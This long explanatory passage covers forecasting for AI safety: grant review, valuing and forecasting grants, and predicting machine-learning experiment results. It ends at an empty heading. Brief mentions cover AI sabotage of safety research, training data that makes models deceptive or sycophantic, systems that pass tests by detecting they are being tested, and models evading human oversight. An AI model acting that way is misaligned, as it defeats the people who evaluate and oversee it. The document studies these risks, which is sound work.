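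*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants with percentile scores of 20 or better and found that, within this group, the scores predicted productivity poorly. *Research Funding*, a later article on the same reanalysis, describes the scores as scarcely better than chance and the differences in median productivity between high and low scorers as trivial. It also cites two smaller NIH studies with similar findings, one of more than 400 renewal applications and one of 1,492 applications for heart, lung and blood research.

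The two findings are compatible. Suppose scores and later results both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3 across all applications. Among the best-scoring fifth, the correlation falls to about 0.15, and scores explain only about 2% of the variation in results. A panel can therefore be fairly useful for separating promising proposals from weak ones but nearly useless for choosing among the promising ones, which is what funders with little money have to do.

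These studies can't show how good panels are at rejecting weak applications, because unfunded applications produce no grant-supported papers to count. Citations are also only a proxy for value. An AI safety project that leads a developer to quietly fix a dangerous flaw might produce no papers.

AI safety reviewers may do better or worse than medical ones, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable study of them. Still, it would be rash to assume they can tell the fifth-best proposal from the fifteenth. If there are 100 proposals and money for ten, a quick review might reasonably cut the list to 25. Asking the same reviewers to score those 25 more finely is unlikely to help much, but new information, such as preliminary results, might. *Research Funding* goes further and argues for a modified lottery.

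### Estimating what past grants were worth

Milestones and citations don't measure how much good each grant did, which is what a funder most wants to know. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers who knew the field to estimate this directly. They compared the nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. These included about $430,000 to Oxford for research on the global politics of AI, $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work, and $1,145,000 to the University of California, Berkeley.

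Participants estimated how many times as valuable one grant had been as another, counting only what would not have happened without the grant. They entered these ratios for pairs of grants in an app. They also filled in a tree, comparing each grant with a reference grant and each reference grant with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. After seeing both sets of answers side by side, they gave a best guess. About a month later, most of them discussed the grants for an hour and then gave a final estimate.

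The two methods often produced conflicting answers from the same person. Each answer was a range that the participant thought 90% likely to contain the true value, and in 19 of 45 cases the two ranges did not overlap. Many participants attributed most of the total value to a single grant. One attributed 71% to the Oxford grant, over three times as much as to the next most valuable grant, although the Oxford grant received only about a tenth of the money. Participants widely considered several of the other grants nearly worthless.

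After the discussion, the final ranges mostly overlapped, but this is weak evidence of agreement because some ranges were very wide. For one grant, the ranges on a common scale included 48 to 90, −16 to 54 and 0.1 to 1,000. The last overlaps with almost any other estimate, and the second includes the possibility that the grant did harm. Sempere considers the convergence weak evidence of accuracy. The participants were his friends and colleagues, had read his partly subjective summaries of the grants, and had just spent an hour persuading each other. As he suggests, a separate group making its own estimates would be a better check, though it would still test whether people agree rather than whether they are right.

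An earlier exercise suggests that researchers find it harder to judge how much more valuable one piece of research is than another than to rank them. In Sempere (2022), *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers compared 15 pieces of research, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Four of them later valued the grants. The six put the works in a fairly similar order but disagreed enormously about the size of the differences. One participant valued the top item at about 10^5 times the bottom one, and another at more than 10^12 times. Individuals also contradicted themselves. One participant's successive comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33.

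A rough ranking of projects is enough when every grant costs the same. But when one grant costs 20 times as much as another, the funder needs to know whether it is worth five times as much or fifty. These people disagreed with each other about that kind of number, and their own estimates were inconsistent.

The method is at least cheap. Sempere estimates that the exercise on the 2018 grants took between 2.6 and 4.9 hours per grant. At $100 an hour, that is at most $490, or about 0.1% of the Oxford grant. The method would therefore pay for itself if it improved the funder's choices even slightly, but estimates that change with the layout of the form may not improve them at all.

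For important decisions, Sempere recommends spending more time and modelling each step by which a project might reduce risk. His quick example concerns the Oxford group, known as GovAI. He assumes a 12% chance that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that the company DeepMind does it if so. GovAI's work then raises the chance that it goes well from 50% to 55%. Multiplying gives

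0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00162,

or about 0.16 percentage points less risk. Sempere's post gives 0.081, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, the answer was 0.52.

These answers differ by a factor of more than six, so none of them should be treated as a measurement. But readers can check the calculation, which they can't do with "71% of the value". They can follow the steps, find the mistake, and see that the result depends almost entirely on the five-point improvement, which Sempere says could be anything from under 0.5 to over 5.

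### Eighteen proposals for $57

AI systems have made it far cheaper to forecast every proposal on a list. In August 2026, FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, used it on 18 AI safety proposals seeking between $50,000 and $2.9 million. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* reports that the forecasts cost $57 in total. On average, the tool ran 78 searches and read 39 pages for each proposal, far more than a grant officer doing triage could manage.

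FutureSearch used *uptake* as a proxy for impact, asking whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a publicly documented action that required significant commitment and relied on the project's new work. Passing citations didn't count. The exact test had to vary by project. ControlAI, a campaign group, needs 250 parliamentarians from the European Parliament and non-US G7 countries to back its public statements. Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, needs two leading AI companies or government institutes to document using them in official evaluations. FutureSearch left out projects that didn't fit the question, such as a shared workspace and a debate show.

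The tool made three forecasts of each outcome, for the donor giving none, part or all of the amount sought. Other funders may step in if the donor gives nothing, so the difference between the forecasts is meant to show the effect of the donor's own money. The table shows seven of the proposals, with the gain per $100,000 added.

| Proposal | Amount sought | Chance with $0 | Chance with full amount | Gain in points | Gain per $100,000 |
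|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
| Evitable (campaigning) | $1,490,000 | 57% | 83% | 26 | 1.7 |
| Token taxes (policy memo) | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 | 5.7 |
| Understanding Trust (theoretical research) | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
| Transluce | $1,960,000 | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp (research programme) | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20.0 |
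| Tarbell Center (journalism) | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 | 1.8 |

ControlAI has the largest gain of the 18 projects but ranks only sixth in gain per dollar. AI Safety Camp ranks first per dollar, at more than six times ControlAI's rate, although it ties for twelfth in total gain. A donor with $1 million could fully fund ControlAI for a gain of 31 points, or spend $964,000 to fully fund AI Safety Camp, Understanding Trust, the token tax memo and the Center on Long-Term Risk (which gains 17 points for $400,000) for a total gain of 59 points.

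The gain per dollar also depends on the size of the grant. The first $250,000 raises ControlAI's chance from 39% to 54%, or 6 points per $100,000. The remaining $750,000 adds 16 points, or about 2 per $100,000. A donor who compares only full requests would miss that the first quarter of the money brings almost half of the gain.

Neither order ranks the projects by worth, because the outcomes aren't equally valuable. FutureSearch says the same of its own table. Adding the 59 points together makes sense only for a donor who values two safety groups adopting a camp's research as much as 250 parliamentarians signing a statement. The prioritisation model described earlier accounts for such differences by multiplying each probability by a gain, but the exercise doesn't estimate those gains.

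The result also depends on where the company set each threshold. ControlAI started with 120 to 130 qualifying signatures, and FutureSearch estimates that $250,000 would bring another 25 to 45. If the threshold had been 150 signatures instead of 250, the group would very probably have reached it without the donor. The gain would then have been close to zero, even though the money would have brought in just as many signatures. The Tarbell Center's small gain may partly reflect a low threshold, since its chance of success is already 78% without the donor's money.

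### Checking the tool against an ordinary agent

For three of the proposals, FutureSearch also gave the same questions to Claude Code, an AI agent that anyone can buy. The forecasts for a donation of nothing were:

| Proposal | FutureSearch | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 21% | 25% |
| ControlAI | 39% | 55% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 28% |

Claude Code was more optimistic each time, by 12 points on average. The median gain from full funding across the 18 proposals is about the same, at 13 points. A tool that is too optimistic about a project by the same amount at every funding level could still get the gain right, because the error would cancel out when one forecast is subtracted from the other. Comparing the gains the two agents forecast would test this, but FutureSearch reports only their starting points.

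The reasons behind the forecasts are more informative. Claude Code accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters, and treated an evaluation of the campaign as independent despite a notice at the top that its authors overlapped with ControlAI's staff. But Claude Code found more than FutureSearch's tool on the GPAI Policy Lab, which is working on ways to prove how a model was trained. It found that the lab's head sits on the scientific panel that advises on the European Union's AI Act, and that enforcement of the relevant rules began in August 2026. Both facts make uptake more likely, and FutureSearch's tool missed them. A donor would probably do well to run two different agents and read the evidence wherever they disagree, since that costs only a few dollars.

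FutureSearch says it is confident in its forecasts because its tool has beaten all the leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions. FutureSearch sells the tool and chose the three proposals for the comparison. None of the 18 questions has to resolve before the end of 2028.

Even then, they won't settle much. The forecasts add up to about 5.9 expected successes out of 18 if the donor funds nothing, and about 8.5 if the donor spends $15.8 million to fund everything. If the outcomes are independent, chance gives each total a standard deviation of about 1.8, so seven successes would fit either forecast. Each project will also have only one level of funding, so nobody will see what it would have done with the others.

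FutureSearch sensibly notes that its tool didn't contact the applicants, that its explanations can contain mistakes, and that it does little checking of warning signs that barely affect the forecast. A project could be badly run, or even harmful, and still have a good chance of uptake. The company therefore recommends further checks before any funding is awarded. The exercise helps funders decide which of the 18 applicants to call first, and $57 is a very reasonable price for that.

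### Is forecasting itself worth funding?

Forecasting projects compete with AI safety projects for some of the same money, and in 2026 a dispute broke out over whether forecasting deserves it. One critique, *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, comes from a forecaster once ranked first on Manifold. He says funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He credits other causes with getting hens out of cages, saving lives from malaria, or getting AI laws passed, but sees no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. He suspects that the movement keeps funding forecasting because it is enjoyable and has become part of the movement's culture.

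He also argues that forecasters start with a tool and then look for a problem to use it on. He says that if forecasts were really useful, funders would spend most of the money on teams answering important questions, but much of it has gone to platforms and software.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) replied and declared his interest. He says FRI has informed AI companies' policies on increasingly capable models and advised senior US national security officials, but that he can't publish most of the details. His best public example involves Coefficient Giving. Forecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament had predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and FRI had found that progress on those benchmarks wouldn't settle disagreements about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament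 in its announcement. FRI says the funder told it that the forecasts had played a part.

This is a decent example of a forecast affecting which projects get funded. The conclusion that the field needed harder benchmarks was right even though the tournament's participants badly underestimated how fast scores would rise. We can't tell from this example whether Coefficient Giving would have invited the same proposals without FRI.

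The rest of FRI's public evidence consists mainly of citations in sources such as the *International AI Safety Report*, RAND's work and major newspapers. One critic objected that being cited, or even influencing a policy, doesn't show that the policy got better. FRI's chief executive agreed that influence alone isn't enough, but compared FRI with think tanks and organisations that publish data for general use, whose effects are also hard to measure. The comparison seems accurate, but a funder choosing between FRI and a technical safety project still has to estimate the value of both.

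He also concedes that the impact of forecasting research has fallen far short of his hopes, and that the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress has disappointed him. He expects AI to cut the cost of good forecasts by a factor of more than 100, and he expects it to become clear in the next few years whose forecasts of AI deserve trust. Both changes would make forecasting more useful, though cheaper forecasts could also be a reason to spend less on producing them.

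Others in the discussion were more ambivalent. An organiser of the annual AI forecasting survey, whose 2025 results appeared earlier, wrote that it was meant to show how fast AI was moving compared with expectations and to identify good forecasters, not to guide important decisions directly. He spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and called the choice to run it borderline. Another reader credited prediction markets with making overconfident forecasts rarer, such as the 99% chance of winning that prominent news outlets gave Hillary Clinton before the 2016 US presidential election.

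By February 2026, Coefficient Giving was already winding down its Forecasting Fund. It had planned to award $8–10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, but a notice from that month in its *Request for Proposals* says it expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for AI. Forecasting projects will presumably now have to compete directly with other AI safety work, which is roughly what the critics wanted.

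The dispute conflates whether to use forecasts when choosing among grants with whether to fund forecasting research and platforms. Using forecasts takes a few dollars or a few hours per proposal, so it needs to improve the choices only slightly to be worthwhile. Funding research and platforms would have to do much more good. Spending $100 million on them would have to do as much good as, for example, raising the value of $1 billion of other grants by 10%. The public evidence falls far short of showing that it would, though FRI's confidential work might add to that evidence.

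An experiment could provide better evidence on both. An economist in the discussion, who helps run a forecasting platform for social science, said she knew of no randomised trials of whether forecasts improve decisions and was working on one. A grantmaker could run a small version in its next funding round by showing forecasts to the reviewers of a random half of the proposals and recording how often the forecasts changed their recommendations. That would show within weeks whether reviewers use the forecasts, but learning whether the changed decisions were better would take years.

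## Can the results of experiments be predicted before they are run?

Many machine-learning experiments finish within hours or days, so forecasters can build a track record on them much faster than on grants. AI agents can now propose far more experiments than anyone has the compute to run. A team that can run only three out of sixteen has to choose them from their descriptions alone. If a forecaster can tell from those descriptions which experiments will work, the team can run only the most promising ones.

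### Which of two ideas works better?

The simplest version of the task is to predict which of two ideas will do better, such as two methods of jailbreaking a chatbot. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a large set of such pairs by using a language model to extract ideas and results from papers at the main AI conferences. Both results in a pair had to come from the same paper, because different papers use different settings. The winner was the idea that did better on more benchmarks, and the researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Student annotators then checked the test pairs against the papers. They found errors in 11% of the labels they sampled in the first round and 2.5% in the fourth.

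The researchers built the forecasting system by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (training it further) on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and connecting it to a tool that finds and summarises related papers. Every test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the cut-off for the model's training data, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. The system chose the better idea in 77% of the 1,585 test pairs. With the search tool but no fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%.

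Researchers mostly publish ideas that beat the alternatives, so a forecaster could do well on published papers just by spotting which idea was the paper's own. Wen and colleagues partly checked for this and found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer idea won or lost. They also tested 289 shortcuts suggested by a language model, such as preferring the more specialised idea. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the shortcut favoured the winner and 68.5% when it favoured the loser. Surface features may therefore explain some of the system's success, but it still does fairly well when those features favour the wrong idea.

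The study also compared the system with people on 45 pairs about natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%).

With so few pairs, both figures are very uncertain. The standard error of a share p from n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), about 7 percentage points here, so the 95% interval is about 50% to 78% for the system and about 34% to 63% for the experts.

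The system and the experts judged the same pairs, so a fairer test looks only at the pairs that one side got right and the other got wrong. The system missed 16 pairs. Its seven-pair lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the experts got at most one of those 16 right. Experts who were guessing would get about eight right, so the lead could easily be luck. Using only the best-performing expert on each topic raises the human score to 60%, two pairs behind the system, but this overstates human accuracy because those experts were chosen after their scores were known.

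The last test used 33 unpublished comparisons between a new way of prompting a language model and an existing baseline. Checking the predictions was slow, because implementing an idea took researchers 103 hours on average. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%, with an interval from about 47% to 80%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Always picking the baseline might also have scored more than 50%, if most of the new ideas failed.

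### Why guessing can score 25%

Language models often favour whichever option comes first. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues tested the system on every pair of ideas twice, swapping the order the second time, and counted a pair as correct only if the system chose the better idea both times. Under this rule, a model that always chooses the first option scores zero, and one that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average.

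A model can therefore score near 50% and still have some skill. If a model gives consistent answers on a share c of pairs and is right on a share a of those, its score is c × a. Suppose it is consistent on 60% of pairs and right on 85% of these. Its score is 51%, which looks like chance. But a user who trusted the consistent answers and tossed a coin for the rest would be right 51% + 20% = 71% of the time. Wen and colleagues' conclusion that off-the-shelf models do no better than random guessing may be too harsh. Under this rule, the system also faced a stricter test than the experts, who judged each pair once.

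Much smaller models can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained models with 8 billion parameters. Under the same order rule, Qwen3-8B scored 20.1% before training, which is worse than guessing, and 77.1% afterwards. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without special training.

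The training and test ideas came from the same years, so the 77.1% doesn't show that the model can forecast later research. On the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, the best of the small models scored 67.5%, about ten points below the system built for those pairs. On 705 pairs from outside NLP, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the best small model got 49.1% and GPT-5 got 46.0%. Both scores are well above 25%, but the models still gave many wrong or inconsistent answers.

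The model's explanations were sometimes worse than its choices. The version that scored 67.5% often justified its pick by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Such explanations would do very little to help a research manager decide when to trust the model.

### How large will the gain be?

Picking a winner from each pair doesn't show how much better it is, which matters when experiments differ in cost. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well five current models could predict the effects of 288 proposed changes to programs for eight small machine-learning tasks, such as sorting toxic comments and predicting taxi fares. Each model was given the existing code, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

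The best of the five models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, meaning that its predictions and the actual results shared about half of their variation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.38, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 had 0.13. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations.

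If predictions and results follow a bell curve, the idea with the highest prediction has, on average, √R² times the best idea's advantage over a typical one. For Opus 5.5, that is √0.49, or 70%. The best of 16 ideas is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the model's top pick would average about 1.24 above it, while a random pick would average the mean. Underestimating every effect by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking, but it would make an expensive experiment look like worse value than it is.

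Real lists of candidates are probably harder to rank. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that the results would be spread out. A research team chooses among ideas that are all meant to help, so its results will probably fall in a narrower range, which usually means a weaker correlation, as with grant reviews. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another, so a team would need to check a model on its own kind of experiment before relying on it.

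Some forecasting error is unavoidable because the same experiment can give different results when repeated. Bansal and colleagues couldn't measure this variation because they ran each idea only once. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reran 24 experiments nine times each to estimate it, then asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same project. Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61, as a fraction of the typical change from one experiment to the next. Random variation would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

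### What old experiments add

A forecaster who has seen similar experiments should do better. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this. A *research world model*, in the paper's sense, predicts what a given change will do in a given research setting. The paper uses an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 5, and adds descriptions and results of past experiments to its prompt. The researchers gathered 2,653 records from nine settings, or "environments", which cover the initial training of language models, later training in mathematics and coding, and the speed of a finished model. Producing the records took 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips.

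In the five environments where the model could see earlier records from the same environment, its average rank correlation with the true order rose from 0.506 without the records to 0.774 with them. In one of these environments, Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models, and the weakest with records (0.64) ranked the changes slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). Giving Opus 5 more time to reason, but no records, raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

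The researchers then had each method choose three of 16 candidates. The table shows the average regret, which is the gain lost by missing the best candidate. "Nearest neighbours" is a simple statistical method that predicts the median result of the most similar past experiments.

| Environment | Random choice | Opus 5, no records | Opus 5, with records | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
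| Training a small language model (bits per byte) | 0.0132 | 0.0028 | 0.0007 | 0.0018 |
| Training a diffusion language model (bits per byte) | 0.0109 | 0.0031 | 0.0005 | 0.0018 |
| Later training in mathematics (percentage points) | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Later training in coding (percentage points) | 4.16 | 2.20 | 0.83 | 2.12 |
| Speed of a finished model (tokens per second) | 4.31 | 3.60 | 2.53 | 1.62 |

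Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. In the first row, the model avoids most of the loss from random choice before it sees any records, and the records reduce the loss by another 0.0021. That reduction is small compared with the noise, because retraining the unmodified model with different random seeds gives scores with a standard deviation of about 0.0054. The best of the 16 candidates is therefore partly the best by luck. The reduction in coding looks more substantial, at nearly 1.4 percentage points.

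In the last row, Opus 5 with records ranked the whole list of speed experiments much better than nearest neighbours did, with a rank correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.62. But nearest neighbours had lower regret when only three experiments could be run.

### When records come from somewhere else

Because a team starting a new project has no records of its own, Wang and colleagues tested whether the model could use 244 records from four environments to predict results in a fifth. Across five language-model training environments, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and the average regret fell by 52%.

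The records helped little with Marin, one of the five. Its rank correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.50, which could easily be chance, and its regret rose slightly, from 0.00074 to 0.00079. A team that saw only the average would have expected a clear improvement.

Records from other environments can also mislead a forecaster that takes them at face value. Muon is an algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and most such changes had improved results in the other environments. The nearest-neighbours method therefore predicted that a Muon variant would improve the score by 0.018 bits per byte in an environment called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant worsened the score by 0.036. Opus 5, which had no records, had predicted that it would worsen by 0.035. This is another example of the reference-class problem, since the past cases looked similar but had a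 different starting point.

Research usually runs over many rounds, with each result informing the next choice. Wang and colleagues imitated this by replaying experiments with known results. In each of eight rounds, the model received 16 new candidates and chose three to "run". Over five such trials, starting with 244 records from the same environment, rather than none, raised the best gain found by 15.8% on average. Starting with 244 records from other environments raised it by 11.6%.

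Forecasting scores for 16 candidate experiments costs about $6.30, while running a typical experiment costs about $127 in computing. Building a record of past experiments costs far more than forecasting. The 15.8% gain came from using 244 past experiments to choose 24 new ones. Each trial had only 128 candidates, so a team with no archive could have run them all for about half the cost of building one. Old records are worth having when somebody has already paid for them or when many later projects will use them.

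### Forecasts inside a working research agent

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasts speed up research that is under way, which replays can't show. The test, run at Meta, used an AI agent that spends 24 hours improving its solution to a machine-learning problem. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate changes, a language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner.

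Having the forecaster choose among 15 candidates at each step raised the agent's average score over 20 tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. Letting the forecaster run small pilot experiments before choosing raised the score to 0.729. An idealised selector, which ran all 15 candidates at every step without using extra time, reached 0.748. Forecasting alone achieved about 40% of the idealised selector's improvement, and forecasting with pilots achieved about 70%.

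Both versions took about 15 hours to reach the score that the ordinary agent reached in 24. The version with pilots started slowly because the pilots used up some of the 24 hours, but it later overtook the other. A team with only a few hours might do better without pilots.

### Which safety results can anyone predict?

Nearly all of these forecasts are about capability or efficiency, such as how well a model predicts text or how fast it runs. A few of the pairs in Wen and colleagues' test concern safety, including some that compare how often jailbreaking methods succeed. Alignment was one of the five topics in the contest with experts, but each topic had only 6 to 12 pairs, too few to show whether safety ideas are easier or harder to predict. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), researchers and ten AI models often failed to predict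 the results of six experiments.

The largest direct test measured whether language models can predict how training data will affect a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on data with a narrow flaw can sometimes make it misbehave much more widely, and developers usually find out only by testing the finished model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions asking whether a particular dataset would make a particular model clearly more prone to a failure such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Leading language models did poorly when asked directly, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5.

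Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the work between two AI systems. One reads the dataset and reports any harmful patterns. The other rates how coherently the data push towards the failure in question, and its highest rating for any failure is used to measure how broadly the data push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these two ratings with the failure's base rate and how prone the model was to that failure before training. The formula achieved an AUC of 0.80 on new datasets and five models more capable than any used to fit it.

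The method's Brier score was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases were failures, so forecasting 22% every time would have scored about 0.172, and the method's score was roughly a fifth lower. With a balanced test set and a cut-off chosen in advance, it classified 69.7% of cases correctly. If it recognises failures and non-failures equally well, about 39% of the cases it flags in the original mix would be real failures. An auditor who checked only the flagged cases would find nearly twice as many failures per check as one who chose at random, but would miss about 30% of all failures.

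This study measured failures using multiple-choice questions, and the answers may not match how a model behaves in conversation. Chen and colleagues used their ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real training dataset. The resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but showed little advantage over models trained on all the data when their open-ended behaviour was audited.

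Some other safety results can be measured, such as whether an unlearning method survives a specified set of attacks. But many important questions have no agreed score, so nobody can build a list of 1,585 winners and losers for them. These questions include whether an explanation of a model's inner workings is correct, and whether human oversight would hold up against a model trying to evade it.

Jaffe and Sherburn provide some evidence that AI systems choose experiments more efficiently when they know how their work will be scored. In their main test, an AI system chooses a series of experiments, and they compare the compute it needs with what the best human expert needed. On four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 was 1.12 times as efficient as the expert when it knew the scoring rule and 0.54 times as efficient when it didn't. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four tasks. The expert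 had also known the rule, so the second comparison slightly favours the expert, but safety researchers often have to work without such a rule.

Safety teams may also need forecasts that give believable probabilities, so that a team deciding whether to rely on a safeguard can find the test most likely to change its decision. A ranking is enough for a team trying to raise a benchmark score, because it can run the experiments ranked highest. Of the forecasting methods tested here, only the one for training data was scored on its probabilities.

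Wang and colleagues note that better prediction could speed up work on AI capabilities as easily as work on safety. Capability researchers will probably benefit first, since they have clearer scores and more past experiments to learn from. Safety teams could start to catch up by recording a probability before each experiment and keeping the results, especially the failures, because papers leave out most of them.

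## How should a fixed number of test runs be divided?

A research team usually has to pick an experiment from its description, but a tester can run a small test first and use the result to decide whether a larger one is worthwhile. Testers can do this when choosing which systems to test, which scenarios to run on each system, and how often to repeat them.

### Screening systems before studying them

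Screening models by the amount of computing used to train them requires no test runs. Developers know this amount, and a common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below two legal thresholds: the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers developers of models above 10²⁶.

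Training compute is a reasonable first filter because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But it misses small models trained on a larger model's answers, and specialised biology models that need little compute. It also misses what a finished model gains from better tools or more time to reason. Nor does it account for safeguards, so a model with strong safeguards would rank the same as one trained with the same compute that has none.

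Automated tests usually come next, and a bad enough result leads to a longer study by experts. Many developers describe rules of this kind in safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of these against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It recommends if-then rules, under which a developer must pause if a measured sign of danger reaches a set level, unless it can show that its safeguards have reached a matching level. It also recommends a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. For automated tests, this means setting the threshold for further study well below the level that would be dangerous. A lower threshold produces more false alarms, which can quickly fill the follow-up schedule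 when dangerous systems are rare.

The frameworks were a weak basis for such a scheme. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable, and they often relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition. An automated test can't trigger a deeper one if nobody has decided which score should trigger it. Most developers also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, so a system could pass every automated test and still be dangerous in a way nobody had listed. A dangerous system could also pass if it detects that it is being tested. These scores reflect what developers promised in writing in 2025, and their actual practice may be better or worse.

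Expert studies miss things too, mostly because they are slow and narrow. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices covered only three tasks, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

The misses add up across stages. Suppose that 80% of dangerous systems exceed the compute threshold, that automated tests flag 90% of those, and that expert studies confirm 90% of the flagged ones. The whole process catches 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, of dangerous systems. Better expert studies could raise this to 72% at most, because experts don't study the systems that the cheaper screens missed.

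### Choosing the next run

Suppose testers have 50 runs in which to evaluate an AI agent. A *scenario* is a complete task, such as cancelling a passenger's booking, and the agent may succeed at it on one run and fail on the next. Testers would learn more by using each result to help choose the next scenario than by running every scenario equally often.

To do this they need to track what they know about each scenario's failure rate. They can start by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians write as Beta(1, 1). Each failure adds one to the first number and each pass adds one to the second. After f failures and s passes, the distribution is

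Beta(1 + f, 1 + s), with a mean of (1 + f) / (2 + f + s).

This is the earlier formula for adjusting a base rate for a few new cases, with a starting point that counts as two cases, one of them a failure.

Take a refund scenario with an impact of 5, meaning that a failure would be five times as bad as one with an impact of 1. It has failed once in four runs, which gives Beta(2, 4) and a mean of 2/6. A baggage question has an impact of 1 and has failed three times in four, which gives Beta(4, 2) and a mean of 4/6. Multiplying by impact gives

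refund: 5 × 2/6 = 1.67; baggage question: 1 × 4/6 = 0.67.

On these figures the refund scenario deserves the next run, although it has failed less often.

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, adds some randomness to the choice:

1. For each scenario, draw one failure rate at random from its current distribution.
2. Multiply each draw by the scenario's impact.
3. Run the scenario with the highest product.
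4. Add the result to that scenario's distribution, and start again.

If the draws were 0.10 for the refund and 0.70 for the baggage question, the products would be 0.5 and 0.7, so the tester would run the baggage question. With these distributions, the tester would choose the baggage question about 14% of the time. If both scenarios had ten times as many runs and the same proportion of failures, the distributions would be narrower and that figure would fall to about 4%. If some runs cost more than others, the tester can divide each product by the cost of the run.

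If a tester always runs the scenario with the highest mean, a single lucky pass can hide a bad scenario permanently. Suppose the refund scenario has now failed 8 times in 20 runs, for a mean of 41%. A cancellation scenario with the same impact has had one run, which it passed, for a mean of 33%. As long as refunds keep failing about 40% of the time, a tester who ranks by the mean will never try the cancellation again, even if its true failure rate is 80%. One pass is very little evidence, so the distribution for the cancellation's failure rate is still wide, and a random draw from it is higher than the draw for the refund about 36% of the time. Thompson sampling therefore soon gives the cancellation another run. If it keeps passing, its distribution narrows around a low rate and the tester rarely runs it.

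### What 50 runs found

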